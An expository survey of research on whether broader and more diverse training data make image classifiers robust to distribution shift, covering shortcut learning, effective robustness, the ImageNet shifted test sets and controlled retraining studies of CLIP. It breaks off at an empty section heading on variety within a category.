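# Does breadth and diversity of training experience buy robust generalization?

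## What robust generalization and diverse experience mean

In machine learning, *generalization* is a model's success on cases that it did not see in training. Engineers usually measure it by randomly splitting a dataset, training the model on one part and testing it on the rest, so the test cases statistically resemble the training cases. *Robust* generalization is success on cases that lack this resemblance, such as photographs from another country, or drawings when the model was trained on photographs. One popular proposal for achieving it is to give models broader experience, meaning more kinds of images, places, objects and tasks. Whether that works is an empirical question, but it is hard to pin down because people use "broader experience" and "more data" to mean several different things.

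### Distribution shift and shortcuts

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to name the type of business from a photograph of its shopfront. All 200,000 training photographs were taken in the United States, Canada or Mexico in 2019 with one camera system. The error rate roughly doubled on French shopfronts. Photographs from earlier years or an older camera raised it much less, plausibly because French buildings and shop signs look different, while a change of year or camera has no obvious visible effect. Researchers call test data like the French photographs *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and data that match the training data *in-distribution*.

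(The same team also tried adding distorted copies of the training images, a cheap way to manufacture variety. None of the distortions helped much with France.)

When a classifier works on American shops but does poorly on French ones, a common explanation is that it learned a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training data by using a cue that does not determine the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example, a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when the experimenters moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position and ignore their shape.

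At least three rules solve that training set. One uses shape, one uses position, and one counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. All three do equally well on the training images and on any test set from the same shuffle, so nothing in the data favors shape. People favor it because they already have expectations about stars and moons. The link between position and category is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but breaks when conditions change. Shape is the *relevant feature* because it determines the right answer, and so it stays predictive when other things change.

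Another million images with the same layout would not have helped. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that shortcuts do not disappear just because a dataset grows by a few orders of magnitude. Putting the stars and moons in random positions would have ruled out the position rule, but the network might then have counted white pixels, so the sizes would have had to vary too. The example illustrates the case for diverse experience and its main difficulty, which is that the right properties have to vary. Changing the architecture can also help. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have taken the position shortcut.

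### Four meanings of "more data"

The simplest meaning of diverse experience is the number of training examples. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied only that number. Networks learned to name two properties of an image, such as a digit and its color, with three values of each. The training images contained only three of the nine possible combinations. When the number of images of those three combinations rose from 7,500 to 30,000, the networks were near-perfect on familiar combinations but still 60 to 80% worse on the other six.

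Here, the *diversity* or *breadth* of a dataset means the number of distinct kinds of situation it contains. Two recent studies of agents, which are models that take actions, compare the effect of increasing diversity with that of adding more examples. *DIVE* (2026) studies language models that use software tools. Widening the training tasks from one domain of tools to four, with the total fixed at 12,000 examples, improved results on unfamiliar benchmarks. The improvement was larger than that from quadrupling the number of examples of a single type of task. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated warehouse robots. More recordings of the same tasks raised scores on those tasks, but scores on held-out tasks levelled off, and adding tasks helped more. The two studies count different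 things, domains of tools in one and warehouse tasks in the other, so their amounts of diversity can't be compared directly.

Then there is how evenly and independently the properties vary. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, treat an image as the product of a set of attributes, and a distribution shift as a change in how often the attributes and their combinations occur. Suppose a model has to name the shape *y* of an object, and the object also has a color *a*. The frequency of each pairing factors as

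p(*y*, *a*) = p(*y* | *a*) · p(*a*).

Trouble can enter through either factor. If p(*a*) is lopsided, the model sees thousands of blue objects and a handful of red ones, or no red ones at all. If p(*y* | *a*) is lopsided, color gives the shape away, and that is a spurious correlation. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a neat extreme case, a training set of red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. It has three colors and three shapes, and the counts can be perfectly even, but a model has no way to learn from it that shape and color are separate matters. Filling in the other six pairings would add no new color and no new shape, and it would remove the shortcut. (The digit experiment had the same defect. Each digit came in one color, which is probably why quadrupling the images did so little.)

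Finally, *coverage* is the extent to which the training data include the kind of case that appears in the test. A *domain* is a group of data that share a style or source, such as photographs, sketches, or one hospital's scans. *Domain generalization* means success on a domain that was absent from training. If a model trained mostly on photographs but also on some sketches succeeds on other sketches, that is ordinary in-distribution success, however different the sketches look from the photographs.

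Coverage is the easiest of these to overlook because it tends to rise with diversity. Adding more images from the web brings new kinds of image into a dataset, and these may include the kind used in the test. Removing copies of the test images does not solve the problem, because web-scale collections also contain other images in the same style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call this "domain contamination" and distinguish it from duplication.

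### ImageNet and its shifted test sets

Much of the evidence about images rests on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the annual competition that made it the field's yardstick. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, "trained on ImageNet" normally refers to the 2012 competition data, which have 1,000 categories, 118 of them breeds of dog. There are about 1.28 million training images, and the collectors asked for photographs only, with no paintings or drawings. Other researchers have since built test sets that use ImageNet's categories and change something else:

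- ImageNetV2: 10,000 new photographs, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-R: 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, pieces of embroidery and other renditions of 200 of the categories, from Hendrycks and colleagues.
- ImageNet-Sketch: 50,000 black-and-white sketches, fifty per category, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019).
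- ObjectNet: 50,000 photographs of household objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid people to take at home. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unaltered real-world images that remained after the makers of *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) threw out everything that ResNet-50, a standard image network, got right.

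These sets measure different things. ImageNetV2 differs so little from the original ImageNet that people score about as well on both, but models' accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. ImageNet-A consists of images that one network misclassified. Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch present a new domain in the sense above, and only if the model's training data lack drawings.

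Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on the 200 categories of ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of objects, such as paintings and cartoons. The model got 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures in those categories wrong, and 63.9% of the renditions. Training it first on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many labeled images and some 21,000 categories, lowered the error on renditions only to 62.8%. Adding many more kinds of object therefore did almost nothing to help the model handle a change of style. Training on a billion Instagram images could help, but the researchers declined to credit the extra data itself, since Instagram has renditions and ImageNet excludes them.

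### Effective robustness

A model may also do better on a shifted test set simply because it is more accurate overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the tests and the first model's drops only 5, so it seems odd to call the second more robust.

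Their solution is to ask how far a model exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They took 78 models that had learned from the standard ImageNet training set with no special technique for robustness, plotted accuracy on the shifted set against accuracy on the standard set, and fitted a curve, β. The *effective robustness* of a model *f* is its height above that curve:

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

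where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. An ordinary model sits on the curve and has an effective robustness of about zero.

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to their models in which new accuracy equals 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. At 75% on ImageNet, the line gives 63%, a loss of 12 points. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports a loss of only about 6 points for CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained by matching web images to their captions. A CLIP model with 75% on ImageNet would therefore score about 69% on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness would be 69 − 63 = 6 points, compared with 12 for a model that lost no accuracy.

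Effective robustness is useful for studying variety because randomly discarding training images doesn't change it. Both accuracies fall along the curve. Fang and colleagues cite earlier experiments showing this to rule out dataset size as the source of CLIP's advantage, though size still matters a good deal for accuracy.

Effective robustness can be misleading, though. If a quarter of the answers from an ordinary model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2 were replaced with random guesses, its scores would fall to about 56% and 47%. AlexNet, a network from 2012, has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as the degraded model but gets 44% on ImageNetV2, so the random guesses appear to have added about 3 points of robustness. For this reason, Taori and colleagues call a technique useful only if it also raises plain accuracy on the shifted set. The formula also doesn't account for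 whether the training data already covered the shift. A model trained on thousands of sketches may score far above the curve on ImageNet-Sketch without having generalized to anything new.

### The question in testable form

With the number of examples and the architecture fixed, does more variety raise performance on cases unlike any in training?

Wiles and colleagues give a reason to hope that diverse training helps models generalize. A model that has seen circles and squares in both red and blue can learn that color has no bearing on shape, and may then recognize green ones. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognize a Thunderbird from the side and report the angle. The team rendered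 five car models from five ranges of angle, giving 25 combinations, and held some out so that each car and each angle appeared exactly once in the test set. They then trained networks on increasing numbers of the remaining combinations while keeping the total number of images constant, so each added combination meant fewer images of every other.

Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially as the variety grew. Accuracy on familiar combinations slipped, since the same number of images now had to cover a harder task. The team also tested whether the extra combinations had helped only by bringing the training angles closer to the test angles, and found that this did not explain the gain. Two separate networks, one for the car and one for the angle, did far better on held-out combinations than a single shared network. If an experiment changed both the architecture and the data, it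 would therefore be easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

This is fairly good evidence that diverse training helps, but only for a mild form of generalization. Every car and every angle appeared in training, and only the pairings were new. Success on new pairings is called *compositional generalization*, and it may not carry over to a new domain. The amount of variety matters too. When Uselis and colleagues ran their own version, accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most of their datasets only once training included more than about three quarters of all possible combinations. That is feasible for two properties of a simple image, but real scenes have so many properties that no dataset will hold three quarters of the combinations.

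Large models are seldom trained in experiments this well controlled. CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet models in the number and source of its training images, its use of captions, and its training objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

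## Comparing finished image models

The case for varied data began with surveys of existing image models. Researchers ran many models on the same tests and looked for what the robust ones had in common. Such surveys are cheap, and they can include models too expensive for most laboratories to retrain.

### Why so many models fall on one line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as training on distorted images, and 30 were trained on substantially more data than ImageNet contains. The techniques often helped with artificial distortions but did little for unaltered photographs from a new source. A model's effective robustness to distortions correlated only weakly with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24).

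More varied data was the only thing that helped on several natural shifts, and it usually didn't help much. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 came out 2.1 points above the baseline. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points. One that used 300 million images from a Google collection gained 1.1, which cut its loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same Google collection ended up 0.2 points *below* the line, so the images alone can't explain the gain. (On the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R, extra data added up to 29 points. But a network with no extra data, trained to resist images altered to fool it, gained almost 23 there.)

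Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked whether the line appeared only with ImageNet. They tested more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbor methods to modern networks. Like Taori and colleagues, they rescaled both axes of the plot so that a step from 98% to 99% is longer than one from 50% to 51%. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for on these axes.

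| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small images in ten categories | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
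| Wildlife cameras only | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Varying the share of CIFAR-10 used for training from 1% to 80% moved models along the line but not off it. Changing network size or training length had the same effect.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose there are two categories, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and an image is a list of *d* numbers scattered with spread σ around the point *y*μ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply the distance between the categories by α, multiply the spread by γ, and add a displacement of size β in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy satisfies

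Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

When *d* is large, the last term is close to zero because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The relationship is then a straight line whose slope, α/γ, depends on the shift and not on the classifier. With a slope of 0.7, any model with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and any model with 95% falls to about 88%.

In this picture, a better design or more of the same data raises acc₁ and moves the model up the line. To leave the line, the model's weights have to align with Δ. The original data contain no information about Δ, but data from elsewhere might, so when a model rises above the line, it is natural to suspect that its training data are the reason.

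This isn't proof, because an architecture can also have knowledge of a shift built in, as a convolutional network does about position. Outside data also doesn't always help. Pretraining on ImageNet gave the wildlife models a different line, but it only moved the satellite models along theirs. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's many viewpoints help with new camera positions but are less useful for satellite images, which are all taken from straight above. If so, the training data has to vary in the property that shifts, as with the stars and moons.

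### CLIP and the choice of reference test

CLIP rose much further above the line than any of these. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted test sets. It matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's labeled images. Since architecture and data quantity had mostly moved models along the line, CLIP's 400 million varied web images seemed to be the cause. But Radford and colleagues left open whether the images, the captions or the training objective was responsible.

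Another, less flattering explanation for CLIP's robustness is that it had not been trained specifically for ImageNet. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the models, compares an ImageNet-trained network to a student who revises only from past exam papers. When OpenAI fitted a simple classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve. CLIP's effective robustness therefore fell, even though most of its training was unchanged.

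Miller and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ImageNet, and never on CIFAR-10, were also above the CIFAR-10 line, and farther above it than two CLIP models. ImageNet is far narrower than CLIP's data, so breadth probably doesn't explain the difference. A model can apparently gain effective robustness just by not training on the reference dataset.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of reference test can change which models appear more robust. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, and used held-out YFCC images as a second reference test. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when YFCC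 accuracy was. Each group does relatively badly on the test from the same source as the other's training data, so the score predicted from that test is low and the group beats it.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference tests together:

logit(acc_shifted) ≈ *w*₁ · logit(acc₁) + *w*₂ · logit(acc₂) + *b*,

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds of a correct answer. The line becomes a plane. For CLIP models trained on 15 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. For ready-made LAION models that had played no part in fitting the plane, it fell from 22.6 points to 1.3.

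Web-trained models are still much better at recognizing sketches, but their accuracy on LAION images predicts this success. LAION includes drawings, so a test set made from it probably does too, and a good score on that test set may reflect some skill with drawings.

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) kept ImageNet as their only reference. They wanted to study what makes robust models different, and no model stands out once YFCC is added as a second reference. Their choice is reasonable for testing whether a model will keep its ImageNet accuracy on sketches, but Shi and colleagues' measure is the better guide to whether breadth prepares a model for unfamiliar images.

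### Backgrounds and other cues

An overall score also doesn't show which changes a model can handle. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) compared 51 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on pictures labeled by what was unusual about them. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better on six of ten factors, including color, texture and shape. They did worse when the object had an unusual pose or was only partly visible, and about the same when the background was unusual. CLIP models trained on LAION images did better on unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's private dataset, but worse on unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the same trend, so these differences depended on the source of the images rather than their number.

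The result for backgrounds is evidence against the idea that breadth removes shortcuts. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on composite pictures of birds. CLIP recognized 88% of waterbirds against water but only 70% against land. Even after training on hundreds of millions of web images, it evidently still relied partly on the water to recognize the birds.

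Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for the same weakness in real photographs. Their test set, CounterAnimal, has about 13,000 pictures of 45 kinds of animal, each shown against a common background and a rarer one. One CLIP model recognized 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% on grass. More data helped little. For one mid-sized architecture, accuracy fell on the rarer backgrounds by an average of 20.9 points with 400 million LAION images and 20.0 with 2 billion. The drop was 14.4 points with 2 billion images that had been filtered more carefully, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that data quality matters. But converted to log-odds, the three drops are 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86, so most of the apparent benefit of filtering may just reflect higher overall accuracy.

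ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models on CounterAnimal, but the comparison isn't fair because Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds, keeping the ones where it did best and worst. Photographs chosen this way will tend to be hard for similar models, just as ImageNet-A is hard for ResNet-50. So although CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP models share weaknesses, the smaller losses of ImageNet models are poor evidence that they are more robust.

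Backgrounds may not cause most of the drop, since animals photographed in different places may also differ in pose and distance. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid parts of each picture from a CLIP model to find which parts its answer depended on. They attributed only 6.2% of its errors on the easy photographs to the background, and 7.3% on the hard ones. More often the model relied on the animal and mistook it for a similar one, such as a jaguar for a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise reports that separating the animal from its surroundings left the gap almost unchanged for some CLIP models.

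That method could, however, miss cases where the background only affects the choice between two similar animals. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image editor to put objects from 33 categories into 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy on these images fell by 24 points on average, with drops of more than 50 points for some categories and close to zero for others. Flaws in the edited images may explain some of the decline.

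Captions also introduce their own shortcuts. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, but significantly worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with images that contain text.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP beat comparable standard models mostly on natural shifts, and that its advantage generally vanished on the other tests. This fits the suspicion that CLIP's web training data already cover the natural shifts. A fair test of breadth needs images unlike those on the web, and the older tests no longer provide them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures in the web-scraped LAION dataset with the same blur, noise and compression marks as ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted images.

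They therefore designed six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They had 58 models and 19 people sort the resulting pictures into 16 broad categories. A large network trained on 2 billion LAION images and then on ImageNet scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures, 45% on mosaics and 25% on stickers. Even so, the best models roughly matched the best human observer on three distortions and clearly beat that person on the other three, including stickers.

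This is the most encouraging result for web-trained models, because they had probably never seen such distortions. It is weaker evidence that variety helps, since the models also differ in size and architecture. Li and colleagues suspect that some of the success comes from background pixels, and the models' mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's. Training on the distortions themselves was still far more effective than broad training, raising the large network's score to 81% on mosaics and 67% on stickers.

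### When the line breaks or hides failures

Developers can't always rely on higher accuracy on ordinary data to bring robustness, though the straight-line pattern suggests it will. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumors in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on the new one.

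*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relationship can reverse, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. Mislabeled training data and irrelevant "nuisance" features are enough to cause this. A model that uses irrelevant features to fit wrong labels gives those features weight, and if the shift then changes them, the last term in the formula above is no longer negligible.

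Even a good straight-line fit describes only average accuracy. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on pictures where a spurious cue was strong and pictures where it was weak. The gap in accuracy varied widely between categories, so a model with a good average can still depend heavily on the cue in some of them. Different models tended to have large gaps in the same categories, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Shared failures among such diverse models again suggest that the data is the cause, although some categories may simply be harder to recognize without their usual surroundings.

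A few good counterexamples from surveys like these can refute a sweeping claim, and the waterbirds are enough to show that web-scale training doesn't remove every shortcut. But the surveys can't show why CLIP succeeded, because that requires retraining the models and changing one thing at a time. When Fang and colleagues trained CLIP models on ImageNet pictures with captions, the models fell back roughly to the line of ordinary classifiers.

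## Retraining CLIP with one factor changed at a time

Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions instead of category labels, the text prompts that name the categories at test time, and the contrastive loss. They concluded that the distribution of the training images accounted for almost all of the robustness.

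A *contrastive loss* rewards a model for matching things that belong together. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. In training, the model receives a batch of images with their captions and computes *s*ᵢⱼ, the scaled similarity between image *i* and caption *j*. The loss for image *i* is

−ln[exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ)],

which is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. (A second term does the same for each caption.) To classify a new picture, a user writes a prompt for every category, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the prompt closest to the picture.

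### Captions and labels on the same images

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and reliable labels, so they made a dataset, ImageNet-Captions. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an older release of ImageNet listed each picture's web address. The team used these addresses to retrieve the photographer's title, description and tags. They removed profane text and images outside the 2012 training set, which left 463,622 pictures with their original text. The text included the name of the picture's category in 94% of cases.

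They then trained a CLIP model on the pictures and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the pictures and labels. The CLIP model scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the classifier, so comparing their accuracy on the shifted test sets directly would be unfair. They had also trained classifiers on random fractions of the pictures, and those trained on 30% and 40% scored 29.3% and 33.8% on ImageNet, just below and above the CLIP model. Interpolating between these two gives the accuracy to expect on each shifted test set from a classifier that matches the CLIP model on ImageNet. The CLIP model was about one point below that on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and about two points above it on ObjectNet. Training on captions gave no general advantage, and the model was far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

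To test whether half a million captions are too few to teach a model much about language, the team replaced the untrained text network with OpenAI's, which had already learned from 400 million captions. Keeping that network fixed raised accuracy on ImageNet to 38.3% but did not improve effective robustness.

Another variant tests CLIP's loss without photographers' captions. Every caption is "a photo of a" followed by the category's name, so choosing the right caption amounts to choosing the right category, and CLIP effectively becomes a classifier. Trained this way, it scored 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly above the ordinary classifier, with no gain in robustness. Photographers' captions evidently made ImageNet's categories harder to learn, presumably because they often describe something else.

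### The same web images without a language model

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, a model trained on similar images without the language network should also be robust. Fang and colleagues tested this on YFCC-15M, the 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They first trained a network without text using SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it differently, and teaches the network to match them.

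To turn the network into a classifier, the researchers searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories. A picture whose caption mentioned a church got the label "church". They discarded any picture whose caption named no category or more than one. That left 1.7 million labeled pictures, about 11% of the set, and they trained the network further on those.

The YFCC model without a language network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet). A standard CLIP model trained on all the YFCC pictures and captions did only slightly better, at 37.9% and 19.9%. A classifier trained on 60% of ImageNet-Captions scored 41.2% on ImageNet but averaged only 17.0% on the shifted tests. So both YFCC models were more robust than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

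(The experiment did not remove language completely, since the labels came from words in the captions. It shows that a model doesn't need to *learn* from whole sentences, which is the more interesting claim.)

### Prompts, the loss and dataset size

Fang and colleagues also ran more than a hundred tests of the text prompts, using OpenAI's wording, bare category names, synonyms, and category names surrounded by random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. These gains reflect the flaw in the measure described earlier, so they are no reason to credit the prompts with improving robustness.

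To test the effect of the contrastive loss, Fang and colleagues examined several image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet, which showed little or no effective robustness. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture and uses no contrastive loss, did somewhat better, though much worse than CLIP. They did not determine why.

For dataset size, they relied mainly on the earlier finding that random subsets leave effective robustness unchanged.

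This leaves the training distribution as the explanation, and the contrast between ImageNet and YFCC is direct evidence for it. But Fang and colleagues credit a "more diverse" distribution, although they neither measured diversity nor varied it by itself. The pictures in ImageNet-Captions and YFCC all come from Flickr, so the website can't explain the difference. ImageNet's collectors, however, chose pictures to illustrate particular categories and asked for photographs only. YFCC could be better because it has more kinds of picture, because its pictures happen to resemble the test images, as many web images do, or because it lacks some peculiarity of ImageNet.

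### When adding sources dilutes robustness

If web data made CLIP robust because it is diverse, combining several web sources should make it more robust. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six sources, each with 5 to 15 million captioned images: YFCC, LAION, Wikipedia, Shutterstock (stock photos), RedCaps (selected Reddit forums) and Conceptual Captions (general web pages). They trained CLIP models with the same image network on each source and compared the models' effective robustness.

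No source was best on every shift. All six sources gave the same line on ImageNetV2. Shutterstock was best on ImageNet-Sketch and RedCaps was best on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock led on ImageNet-R. These differences look much like differences in coverage. RedCaps and ObjectNet both consist mostly of photographs taken by ordinary people, and the Shutterstock samples that Nguyen and colleagues print include several vector drawings.

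The team then trained models on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The line for these models fell between the lines for models trained on 15 million images from each source alone, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Training on all 30 million images did not lift the line above that of the better source. On each shift, models trained on an equal mixture of all six sources were less robust than models trained on the best single source for that shift.

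A simplified model accounts for the dilution. Suppose again that there are two categories, and let θ be the direction in which the training data separate them. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the corresponding directions for the standard and shifted tests. On the rescaled axes, the slope of the line relating the two accuracies is

*k* · (θ₂·θ) / (θ₁·θ),

where *k* depends only on the tests. A slope closer to 1 means a more robust model. If a fraction *w* of the data comes from source A and the rest from source B, then θ = *w*θ_A + (1 − *w*)θ_B, and both the top and the bottom of the fraction become weighted averages. Take *k* = 1, and suppose that source A gives 4/10 and source B gives 8/10. An equal mixture gives (4 + 8)/(10 + 10) = 0.6. As long as both sources are of some use on the standard test, the result has to lie between the two slopes.

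This derivation assumes away the main benefit people expect from variety. Its model just averages what it has seen, while advocates of diverse data hope that a network will learn which cues change from one source to the next and stop relying on them. A real network could in principle do that and outperform networks trained on either source alone. The result is important because Nguyen and colleagues' networks did not. They behaved so much like averages that the predictions of two separately trained CLIP models, combined with equal weight, fell on the same line as one model trained on the mixture.

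So adding sources does not always help. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones, but following that advice requires knowing which shift to expect. A mixture of YFCC and LAION was still more robust than the worse of the two on each shift, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know where a model will end up. The team also did not measure the diversity of their sources. If LAION already has plenty of sketches, replacing half of it with YFCC's Flickr photographs may reduce the variety that matters for ImageNet-Sketch, even though it doubles the number of sources.

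### Varying the number of styles

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, came closer to varying diversity by itself. They began with ImageNet-Captions and added pictures from DomainNet, a collection of 345 kinds of object in six styles: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and very crude doodles. Some CLIP models learned almost entirely from photographs. Others also learned from four of the five non-photographic styles, and the team tested them on the fifth. They kept the datasets at comparable sizes by removing images as they added styles. (The photograph-only set was slightly smaller than the rest.)

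The test used 15 kinds of object, such as lions, bananas and saxophones. The last column below gives a rough upper limit, which is the accuracy of models that were also trained on images of those objects in the test style.

| Test style | Almost only photographs | Four other styles added | Test style and objects included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
| Clipart | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% |
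| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| Doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% |

For sketches and clipart, the added styles closed a little over 40% of the gap to the ceiling. This is better evidence for diversity than anything in Fang and colleagues' study, because the models improved on a style that the experimenters had deliberately left out. But the benefit depended heavily on which styles they added. Clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles helped little or did slight harm. The models did not improve on paintings, perhaps because paintings have about as much detail as photographs.

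The gain also shrank when the starting data were already varied. Adding the other styles to a base of 12 million captioned web images, which included many sketches, raised sketch accuracy only from 48.3% to 51.2%.

More surprisingly, adding images in the test style could lower accuracy. The team gave the varied models sketches of the 330 other DomainNet objects, but none of the 15 in the test. Accuracy on the test sketches fell slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut: if every sketch in training shows one of the 330 objects, a model can learn that sketches never show a test object, such as a lion. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. As with the red squares and yellow ellipses, the first set of sketches had added both variety and a spurious correlation.

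The failure on doodles is of a different kind. A model trained on varied styles, including doodles of some objects, recognized about half the doodles of those objects but under 2% of doodles of objects that appeared in training only in other styles. The team examined the network's internals and found that the parts it used for doodles overlapped less with the parts it used for other styles, so training on photographs of lions did little to help it recognize doodles of lions.

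### Variety within a category

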